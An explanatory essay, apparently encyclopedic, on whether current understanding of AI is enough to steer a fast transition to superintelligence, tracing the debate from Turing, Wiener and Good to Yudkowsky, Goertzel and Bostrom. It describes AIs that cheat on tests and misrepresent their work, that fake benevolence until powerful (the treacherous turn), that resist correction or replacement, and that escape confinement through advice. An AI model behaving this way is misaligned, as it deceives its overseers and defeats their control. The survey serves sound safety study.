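# Whether current understanding of AI is sufficient to steer a rapid transition to superintelligence safely

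## What is a rapid transition to superintelligence, and what would steering it require?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system, or a collection of AI systems, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists yet, but companies are trying to build one, and they increasingly use AI to do it. This could make the transition rapid, with AI far beyond human ability arriving within months of AI that roughly matches it. Researchers disagree about whether anyone knows enough about AI to get through such a transition safely, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

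The phrase "far exceeds" is open to interpretation. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a very high threshold. It uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. This definition excludes a program such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and does nothing else, but allows a collective of millions of copies of one model to count. A system that outperformed every individual expert would be a superintelligence in the ordinary sense well before it met this test. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence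 is known as the takeoff, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

The main reason to expect a short transition is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, but writers use the term differently. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where humans still do almost all of the work. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Dean Ball (2026), in *Iron Makes Iron*, proposes calling the two cases weak and strong recursion. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more and better iron, which is weak recursion. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and make its own successor, which as far as Ball knows has never happened.

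Recursive self-improvement has begun in the broad sense, which is the sense used from here on, but not in Anthropic's sense. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had recently been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Human researchers remain in control of the process, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

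An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge the workforce again. Software improvements feed back into research fastest, because a company can put a better system to work almost at once, whereas a better chip requires years of manufacturing and construction. An explosion driven by better algorithms alone, with a fixed stock of chips, would be a software intelligence explosion. But ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips, training runs take months, and some tasks may resist automation, all of which would slow this feedback. The paper has 22 authors, including senior researchers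 at OpenAI and Anthropic. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and think it points to an explosion being possible.

Each of these events could happen without the others. Self-improvement may stop after modest gains, as Ord allows. An intelligence explosion may stop short of superintelligence. Superintelligence might also arrive over decades without an explosion, which would leave far more time to study the systems as they develop.

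Finally, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when they cannot check its work. Most of the difficulty is in the cases they cannot check, because developers can usually correct a fault they see. When a system does research faster than its overseers can read, or better than they can judge, they see less and less of what it does.

### How a model comes about

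A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Programmers write the procedure, but a training program sets the numbers. It starts with random values and adjusts them in tiny steps, each time in a direction that makes the output slightly better by some measure. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. Developers then train it further on demonstrations by human experts. For mathematics and programming, they have more recently added training in which the model attempts problems itself and learns from whether it succeeds, as Chan and colleagues describe. These later stages are called post-training, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's international scientific report,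 notes that improvements increasingly come from them.

Developers choose the data, the training method and the measure of success, and training produces whatever numbers score well on that measure. As Genewein and colleagues point out, engineers have the full algorithmic description of an AI system, so they can copy it exactly, pause it or run it on another machine. Biologists have no comparable description of a brain. But a complete list of a model's billions of numbers does not explain why it gives one answer rather than another.

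A model's success in training also does not show which of several possible habits it has learned. If code is judged by whether it passes its tests, training strengthens both honest solutions and tricks that fool the tests. Chan and colleagues note that present systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Developers do not write this behaviour into the model, but discover it afterwards and then have to find out what in the training produced it.

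### Four kinds of understanding

Someone who says that nobody understands AI, and someone who answers that the field understands it rather well, may have different knowledge in mind.

Understanding AI may mean being able to predict what a system will be capable of. A laboratory does this when it estimates, before a training run, how much better a model will get with ten times the computing power. Such estimates use scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to earlier runs. Genewein and colleagues report that these have been highly predictive over a limited range, and that simple versions sometimes break down. Scaling laws are less useful for predicting particular skills. According to heise online's article, current models can excel at complex work and still fail to count the objects in front of them. A formula for average performance would not have predicted that failure.

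Explaining how a system works inside is a separate achievement. For example, researchers might identify the computation that led a model to report a failed test as passed. Interpretability research attempts this by examining a model's internal computations directly.

People also use "understanding" to mean the ability to shape a system's aims, for example by training a coding agent to keep to its assigned task even when nobody reads its logs. Developers have made some progress on this. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists better techniques for training safer models among the important developments of the preceding year. Such progress can come before anyone can explain why the techniques work. Dog breeders changed the temperament of dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, though they could see how each litter turned out and try again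 with the next.

The remaining kind is foresight about how the transition would unfold. Chan and colleagues think the available data are too thin to settle, for example, whether a shortage of chips for experiments would slow the loop down. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer believes that missing data is only part of the problem. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead and came up with very different ones. He suspects this happened because its members were picturing different futures. Some imagined a much stronger version of present AI that proves theorems and breaks into computers with ease but stays mostly in the digital world. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots on its own while still reasoning in terms that people can follow. A third possibility is AI that conceives of the world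 so differently that people could no longer give it useful feedback, just as a dog cannot advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer does not see how one would argue that any of these futures is the likely one.

Having one kind of knowledge about AI does not readily provide another. A company with a good scaling law might be confident that next year's model will be able to break into well-defended computers, but have no idea whether it will do so unasked. A full explanation of a present model would not be enough to predict how its successors will differ, especially if the model helps to design them. And someone with a perfect forecast of the transition might know the month in which control will fail but not how to prevent it.

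### When understanding would be enough

Steering the transition means keeping it on course for an outcome people would accept, which requires noticing errors while people can still correct them. Errors can pass from one AI system to the next. Ord points out that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all the systems after it. Anthropic describes a less dramatic possibility, in which the rare faults of today's models compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control and anything researchers learn comes too late to use.

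Understanding suffices if what people know at the start of the transition, plus what they can learn before mistakes become irreversible, covers everything someone has to know to steer it safely. Knowing more than necessary about one thing does not make up for knowing too little about another. For example, people with excellent forecasts of AI capabilities would still need a way to tell whether a model's good behaviour will last.

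A person can reach a yes or a no by disputing any part of this, including how much people understand at the start. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building it with current methods and current understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". Conitzer recalls that in 2020 Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible*, thought researchers were only beginning to analyse even the simplest systems that make real decisions. Conitzer is not sure that they have come much further since. Neither Scher's concern nor Conitzer's depends on how fast the transition happens.

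Others accept that current understanding is limited but disagree about how much people could learn during the transition. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to bring larger jumps in capability between releases, which would remove the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they may lose both the expertise and the opportunities to spot problems. But AI that speeds up AI development could also speed up safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats as unresolved whether automation advances capabilities more than safety. Governments could also try to allow more time for learning. GovAI's summary of the paper on intelligence explosions (2026) proposes measures including a speed limit on the growth of capabilities and the means to shut down risky experiments.

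How much people would need to know to steer the transition is just as uncertain. Anthropic expects that slow real-world processes would limit the pace of change for most people even after full recursive self-improvement, since learning how a drug affects people over decades of use takes decades, however intelligent the researcher. If delays like this slow the dangers as well as the benefits, institutions would have time to react and could manage with less foresight. The dangers may not be slowed, though, because a misaligned system that stayed inside computer networks would face few of those delays. If Conitzer's most alien scenario came about, people might need knowledge that nobody yet knows how to look for.

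These disputes lead to three main positions. Some hold that theory must come first, so that researchers can say what a system will pursue before they start a process they cannot reverse. Conitzer takes a modest version of this view, asking for clear thinking about the scenarios as a prerequisite. Others would learn by building, because they think researchers can learn things from real systems that no theory anticipates. Anthropic describes most AI progress this way, as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. A third group would let AI do the research. Ball writes that every frontier company's safety strategy already relies on increasingly capable AI for tasks such as monitoring other systems and studying alignment, while Conitzer calls dependence on fully automated alignment research a "Hail Mary".

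Those who favour delay think the necessary knowledge is missing and can only be gained with time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*.

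Some people expect no rapid transition. Genewein and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology", to which societies can adapt without large disruptions. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes observers who compare using AI in AI research to earlier conveniences, such as the spreadsheet that replaced paper. On this view, there is plenty of time to learn and little reason to settle beforehand whether current understanding is sufficient.

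The positions overlap in practice. Anthropic, for example, builds AI systems, uses them for safety research, and says the world should have the option to slow down or pause.

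## What did the first writers think had to be known in advance?

When people first asked what they would need to know about superhuman machines, computers could do little more than play draughts and prove elementary theorems. Between 1951 and 1993, a few mathematicians and computer scientists set out most of the positions that researchers still hold. They disagreed about whether people would gain the necessary knowledge before building such a machine, while building it, or from the machine itself.

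Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, gave two BBC radio talks on the subject. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), written for the discussion programme The '51 Society, he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and at some stage to take control. In the best-known passage of *Can digital computers think?* (1951), broadcast on the Third Programme on 15 May, he supposed that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Even then, he thought, the human species would feel greatly humbled.

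To use the switch, people would have to recognise a strategic moment, and Turing did not explain how. He found thinking rather mysterious and hoped that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they themselves think. If he was right, much of the understanding would come from building, so nobody could have all of it beforehand.

### Wiener's race between machine and overseer

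Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought that an off switch was not enough to control a machine. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that humans would always be able to intervene in what a machine does.

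His counterexample was a program that played draughts. A simple draughts program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces lost and how freely the rest can move, then picks the move with the highest score. The learning version periodically used the record of its past games to calculate which weights would have best matched the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors and the learning procedure, but not the weights, and might not have been able to explain them.

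Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they can make. But he worried that this might take longer than the machine needs to do its work, perhaps by years or generations, so their criticism would come long after it could make a difference. He argued that to prevent a disaster, understanding has to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance. Otherwise, the machine could do irreparable harm before its makers fully understand it.

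He illustrated the point with locomotor ataxia. A patient with this disease may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. Similarly, the owner of an automated bottle factory can stop production whenever he likes, but may go bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. Turing's off switch has the same weakness, since the person holding it may lack the information he needs to know when to use it.

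Wiener thought that where people cannot intervene in time, they must be certain before they start that the purpose they give the machine is the one they "really desire", and not just something that resembles it. One of his examples was W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. His more serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Its makers would have to use war games, and if the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

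Wiener's demand that understanding keep pace with performance is too strong for some machines. An airbag inflates before a driver can react, and people rely on it because engineers have tested it in many crashes and the next crash will resemble those. But such testing gives less assurance about machines that keep learning or meet situations unlike their tests, which were the machines that concerned Wiener. He did not propose a way to meet his demand or say when machines would overtake people. He expected the brain to remain superior at some level of reasoning for a long time, though that level might keep rising. He rejected what he called the naive assumption that it is always better to rush ahead with new powers.

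### Good's explosion

The statistician I. J. Good broke German codes alongside Turing at wartime Bletchley Park. He worked out his argument about machine intelligence in a lecture at IBM, a short essay and a long paper. The paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note of his reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison is with the best individual in each activity, so the threshold is lower than the one Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, which involves tens of thousands of experts working together. From the definition he argued as follows:

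1. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities of human beings.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses humans in all such activities, so it could design better machines than they can, including machines better than itself.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, on one condition, which concerns control.

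The first step is hard to dispute. The second is less secure, because a machine could be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself. The third also needs a premise about how the size of the gains changes from one machine to the next. Suppose that each machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the predecessor improved on the one before it. The improvements then add up to less than twice the first one, however long the process runs, and there is no explosion. Good's argument shows that a feedback loop could exist, but whether it would lead to an explosion depends on facts about the difficulty of design that nobody knew in 1965.

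Good did give reasons for thinking that machines would easily pass the human level once they came near it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he guessed that the main difficulty might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, but only about a million of those years went into the human form. A machine with the potential of a baby might therefore cost many times more than the lizard machine, but one with the potential of the baby Newton might cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In the 1965 paper he similarly estimated that an ultraintelligent machine would probably cost about twice as much as one of ordinary human ability.

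Good also considered how he might be wrong. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case computers would only be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating and composing uninspired music. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. A very large artificial brain might also be impossible to organise and turn out "mentally unbalanced", just as he thought some businesses and countries were too large to run well.

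### The knowledge needed to build it

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He then wrote that designing one would require people to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He spent much of the paper on this. The psychologist Donald Hebb had suggested that a concept corresponds to the joint activity of a large group of brain cells, and Good modified this theory to try to make the brain less mysterious.

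But this was knowledge for building the machine, and he thought people might partly do without even that. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) observed that nobody seems able to imitate intelligence without an accurate understanding of what it is. He then pointed out a gap in this reasoning, since engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. He was discussing the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, wanted it to learn to tell shapes apart without anyone telling it, or even knowing, what distinguished them.

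By 1965 Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, and he thought his theory would only partly explain its behaviour. He did not claim to know anything about the later machines, which other machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He therefore expected human understanding to be incomplete at the start and to get worse with each generation, but he still recommended going ahead.

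The reason is in the opening sentence. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, connects that sentence to the nuclear arms race and other dangers of the time, which Good believed only better thinking could overcome. If that is correct, waiting for more knowledge would be dangerous, because people might destroy themselves before they had finished learning. But the claim holds only if going without the machine is more dangerous than building it, and Good did not compare the two.

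He expected the wait to be short in any case. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half (about 13 to 30 years). In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century.

In the 1959 lecture, Good also suspected that no artificial brain would be of much use until it was near a critical size, and that there would then be only a very short transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He saw special value in the ordinary programs that other researchers were writing to play chess or prove theorems, because machines of intermediate ability would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This early argument for developing AI gradually assumes that what people learn from the intermediate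 machines will still apply to the exceedingly good ones. A note to the 1962 essay gives a reason to doubt this. A colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, had warned Good that experiments on artificial neural networks with too few components could be very misleading, because large networks might behave differently.

### The condition about control

Good's most famous paragraph addresses control only in a condition on its conclusion, which is that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the paragraph often leave out this condition. He reads it as an admission that humans will not know how to control the machine and will have to learn how from the machine.

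Read literally, the condition is close to circular. A docile machine would answer honestly, but people would need its answer less because it would already be doing as they asked. A machine that was not docile could also answer, perhaps with instructions meant to loosen their control. People would therefore have to know which machine they had before they could trust its instructions, unless they could check the instructions themselves.

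On a more generous reading, a machine that is docile at a moderate level of ability might explain, before its more powerful successors exist, how to keep them docile. Current plans to have AI systems do alignment research have the same structure. Here the machine's advice gives people knowledge they lacked, but somebody still has to make the first machine docile without such help.

In 1959 Good wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He did not explain how to do this. He came closest in the 1962 essay, where he suggested training a machine like a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, followed by conversation. But in a note to the same essay he proposed calling a machine's decision a judgement when its designers and programmers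 do not fully understand the logic behind it, and he remarked that reinforcement is liable to produce such judgements. So the training that might make a machine docile could also make it hard to tell whether the training had worked.

Good noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one, because the better one would replace it. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This removes its reason to refuse, but makes a selfish machine more powerful.

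Wiener had already given a reason to doubt that docility would last. People want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He imagined clever Greek slaves who effectively ran the lives of their duller Roman masters. The analogy is imperfect, because a slave has wants of his own before anyone enslaves him, while a machine's makers have some influence over what it wants. Wilks is more optimistic and asks why a superintelligence should not admire its human creators, much as religious people worship theirs. If he were right, docility might come without effort. But this is a hope about how such minds would turn out, and it gives no way to tell whether a particular machine admires its creators.

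### From survival to extinction

Late in life, Good seems to have changed his mind about whether the machine would save humanity. In 1998, when he was 82, he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award and submitted a third-person biographical note. In it, as Barrat quotes him, he recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and said he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

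The evidence for this is Barrat's quotation from the note, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death, and Barrat thinks she was probably the only person who knew of the note. Two of the lines he quotes, the one about survival and another about man building the *deus ex machina* "in his own image", match the published introduction of 1965. The words about extinction depend on Barrat's transcription. In them Good expresses a suspicion, and his only argument for it is the remark about competition.

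Barrat calls this a U-turn, but Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959. His view of politics changed more. In 1962 he wanted there eventually to be a single machine, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought, the two machines would presumably decide to join together, which might even lead to world government. By 1998 he expected rivalry between countries to defeat any attempt at control. More knowledge about machines would not by itself solve that problem, since a country that knew how to build a safe machine might still be in too much of a hurry to build one.

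### Solomonoff's timetable and Vinge's prisoner

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had worked on the mathematics of machine learning since the 1950s, published *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list among the early discussions of an intelligence explosion. The paper describes a series of future milestones, from a very general theory of problem solving to machines far more capable than any single person. Solomonoff thus expected an important piece of theory to arrive before the powerful machines. But that theory would mainly help people build the machines, and it would not tell them which problems a machine will choose to solve. The paper also estimates when each milestone might come and suggests how society could make better use of the very rapid technical growth he expected.

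Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was less confident that people could direct this growth. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

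Vinge also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set him free. This is a serious problem for Good's condition, because Good hoped the machine would advise us on how to control it, and Vinge's prisoner escapes by giving advice. The thought experiment assumes that the masters act on advice they don't understand. Masters who refused would be safer, but they would get much less from their prisoner, and their rivals might be less careful.

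Vinge considered building rules of conduct into the machine instead. He thought rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Five years later, Good gave a similar reason for his own pessimism.

### How would anyone know that a machine was docile?

None of these writers worked out how to verify that a machine was docile, though they did have a test for intelligence. As Good recalled in 1962, Turing had defined thinking, for his purposes, as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter in a humanlike way. An examiner can apply this test without knowing how the machine works. Docility is harder to test this way because it includes what the machine would do in situations the examiner has not created, especially one where people could no longer stop it.

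Good came close to the problem when he answered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated. That is a fair answer to the objection, but different motives can produce the same behaviour for a while. A machine that wants to serve people would behave the same way as one that obeys only while they control the power switch, until the switch stopped working.

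An examiner who looked inside the machine instead could expect only a partial explanation of its behaviour, according to Good, and a late one, according to Wiener. Fairthorne's warning about scale would apply to tests on smaller machines. The remaining possibility is to judge the machine by its advice. Good wrote in 1962 that machines could solve political and economic problems provided that their suggestions were sensible and, he joked, came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He did not say who could tell whether the suggestions were sensible.

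## Does a theory of intelligence have to come before the machine?

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine had to be docile, but left others to work out how to make it docile. Around 2000 a few people took this up as a practical problem, and within ten years they were arguing about whether theory had to come first. Some held that researchers need a theory of an advanced AI's goals, and of how those goals survive self-improvement, before anyone builds such an AI. Others replied that nobody can have such a theory until there are machines to study.

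The theory-first view was centered at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), its researchers spent the institute's first two decades trying to work out the mathematics of superhuman machine intelligence. The most persistent advocate of experiment was Ben Goertzel, who was building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog. The two camps knew each other well. The institute helped fund OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the institute for a time.

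### Goals that accept correction

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how one might build an AI that keeps benefiting people however intelligent it becomes. He ruled out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method would stop working as the AI improved.

Yudkowsky deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, as a cautious engineer designs a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Someone forecasting the bridge's revenue would instead be cautious by assuming half the expected traffic. Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume that the takeoff would last weeks or hours, that nobody could shut the system down, and that the programmers had made fundamental philosophical mistakes. Under those assumptions, the first version to pass the human level must not contain any error that people could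 not recover from.

Together, these assumptions seem to make the task hopeless, since the programmers will certainly make mistakes. Yudkowsky's answer was to build an AI that wants its mistakes corrected. An AI with fixed goals will resist any change to them once it is clever enough, because it will judge the new goals by its present ones and find them worse. He proposed that an AI should treat its goals as guesses, and what its programmers tell it as evidence about the right ones. In one of his examples, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling. An AI that looks for the intention behind the keystrokes can understand the correction. Later it might recognize a mistake in a programmer's thinking in the same way.

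He recommended that commercial developers put each structural safety feature in place one step before it became necessary. For example, the AI had to be willing to accept correction before it was able to resist it. He thought that when a fast takeoff becomes possible depends on computing power and on how well the AI rewrites its own code, and that neither is connected to how much work people have done on its goals. A project could therefore reach that point with the safety work hardly begun.

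This position was milder than the one critics later attacked. Yudkowsky did not ask for a mathematical proof of safety, and he expected programmers to teach the AI much of its morality in conversation. Goertzel called the work the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But Yudkowsky and Soares recall that by 2003 Yudkowsky had realised the problem would be hard.

His next major statement was *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) began by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He also argued that if one badly designed AI can do damage but not cause a global catastrophe, researchers can learn in the ordinary way, by copying each other's successes. It may then be enough for most AIs to be built well, but not if a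 single failure can be catastrophic everywhere.

MIRI argued in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* that testing would not make up for a lack of understanding, because weak AIs with many different motives would all do best by faking benevolence until they were powerful. MIRI also expected external constraints to fail, since they pit human designers against a superintelligence. If both points are right, assurance that the machine is safe has to come from knowing how its goals work.

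### Goertzel asks for the argument

By 2010 commenters on Goertzel's blog were telling him that building AGI without a proof of its friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied that he could not find a clear argument for this written down anywhere. So he constructed one, in the text that IEET, a technology think tank, reposted:

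1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would probably drift into something that has little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a fast takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
4. A fast takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

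Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible but doubted the rest. Human values have changed a great deal over history, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought a fast takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual.

He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which physicists revise. It also requires a precise statement of what "safe" means, and people understand their values mostly through practice and empathy. He suspected that any system that reaches high intelligence on a realistic amount of computing power will be unpredictable to some degree. He thought GOLEM, a design he had sketched, might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to run.

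Goertzel's alternative was to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Scientists would develop a theory from these studies. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. Like Yudkowsky, Goertzel wanted a theory before the most dangerous step, but he disagreed about where it would come from.

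The last stage of this plan has a weakness. Goertzel wrote in the same essay that humanity will not voluntarily halt technological progress. If so, people might find excellent reasons to pause by studying the early systems and still not pause. The companies that had learned most from those systems would then be best placed to go further.

The argument continued in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, offered a paper he had written with Anna Salamon as the latest statement of it. They claimed that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that an intelligence explosion might well follow, and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value. Goertzel found this almost obvious, but it did not show that an AI built without a theory of friendliness would almost surely kill everyone,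 a claim he remembered Salamon making to his students at Rutgers University. He recalled that when he asked her why, she said a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly, and he replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind.

That is a fair reply, because designers choose an AI's architecture and upbringing. But it shows only that the odds are better than for a random mind. How much better depends on how well those choices control what the AI ends up wanting. Muehlhauser conceded that the stronger claim was common at his institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

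### Bostrom's bomb and MIRI's mathematics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Goertzel had listed among those who rejected the Scary Idea, made the fullest case for theory in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called existential catastrophe a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence, which is weaker than "almost sure" but still alarming. He compared humanity before an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb, and judged that people were not ready for superintelligence and would not be for a long time.

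Bostrom's main argument against relying on experiment concerns what he called the treacherous turn. Suppose that, as AI systems get smarter, self-driving cars crash less and robots have fewer accidents. For years, people observe that smarter AI is safer. Eventually they build a system that understands its situation and has goals of its own, and it behaves well because it is still weak. When it becomes strong enough to win, it stops behaving well. The earlier record is accurate, but it makes people more confident just as the danger is growing. The argument establishes that this could happen, but how likely it is depends on whether training tends to produce systems with long-term goals that conflict with ours. In 2014, there was hardly any evidence about that.

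MIRI meanwhile described the theory it wanted in a 2014 agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which became known as agent foundations. Its questions included how an AI should reason about a world that contains the AI itself, how it should make decisions, and how it can be made to accept correction. MIRI's researchers posed most of these questions without regard to the limits of real computers, and justified this with the history of computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, by following every possible line of play to its end. Engineers then took almost half a century to write programs good enough to beat the world champion. Nobody could give a comparable description of a safe superintelligence, even with unlimited computing power, which suggested to MIRI that a basic idea was missing.

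One of their problems bears directly on recursive self-improvement. It concerns an AI that acts only if it can prove, within some formal system of mathematics, that the action is safe. The AI is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same formal system. To approve the successor in advance, the AI has to conclude that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The AI would therefore have to either check every one of its successor's actions itself, which defeats the purpose of a cleverer successor, or give the successor a weaker formal system, in which case each generation can prove less than the one before.

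Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. In 2016 other MIRI researchers published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, though it takes far too much computation to be practical. These were advances in logic, but no one was building AIs that act only on proofs, so it was unclear how much they would apply to the machines people would actually make.

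### Raising a baby AGI

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argued in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015) that this kind of theory could never provide a guarantee. An AGI would have to adapt to situations its designers had not foreseen, so its behaviour would depend on its experience as well as its design. They argued that even with the full source code, nobody could predict what it would do over the longer term in a complex and unknown environment. They concluded that researchers will not be able to say much about an AGI's behaviour until they have one to study.

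They thought this acceptable because the first AGI would begin like a baby, with little knowledge and only the resources that people gave it. It could not charm its caretakers or hide its intelligence from them, and they should easily notice if it were radically improving itself. No single step would take it from harmless to a threat to humanity. People could teach it what to value, watch the results, and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with.

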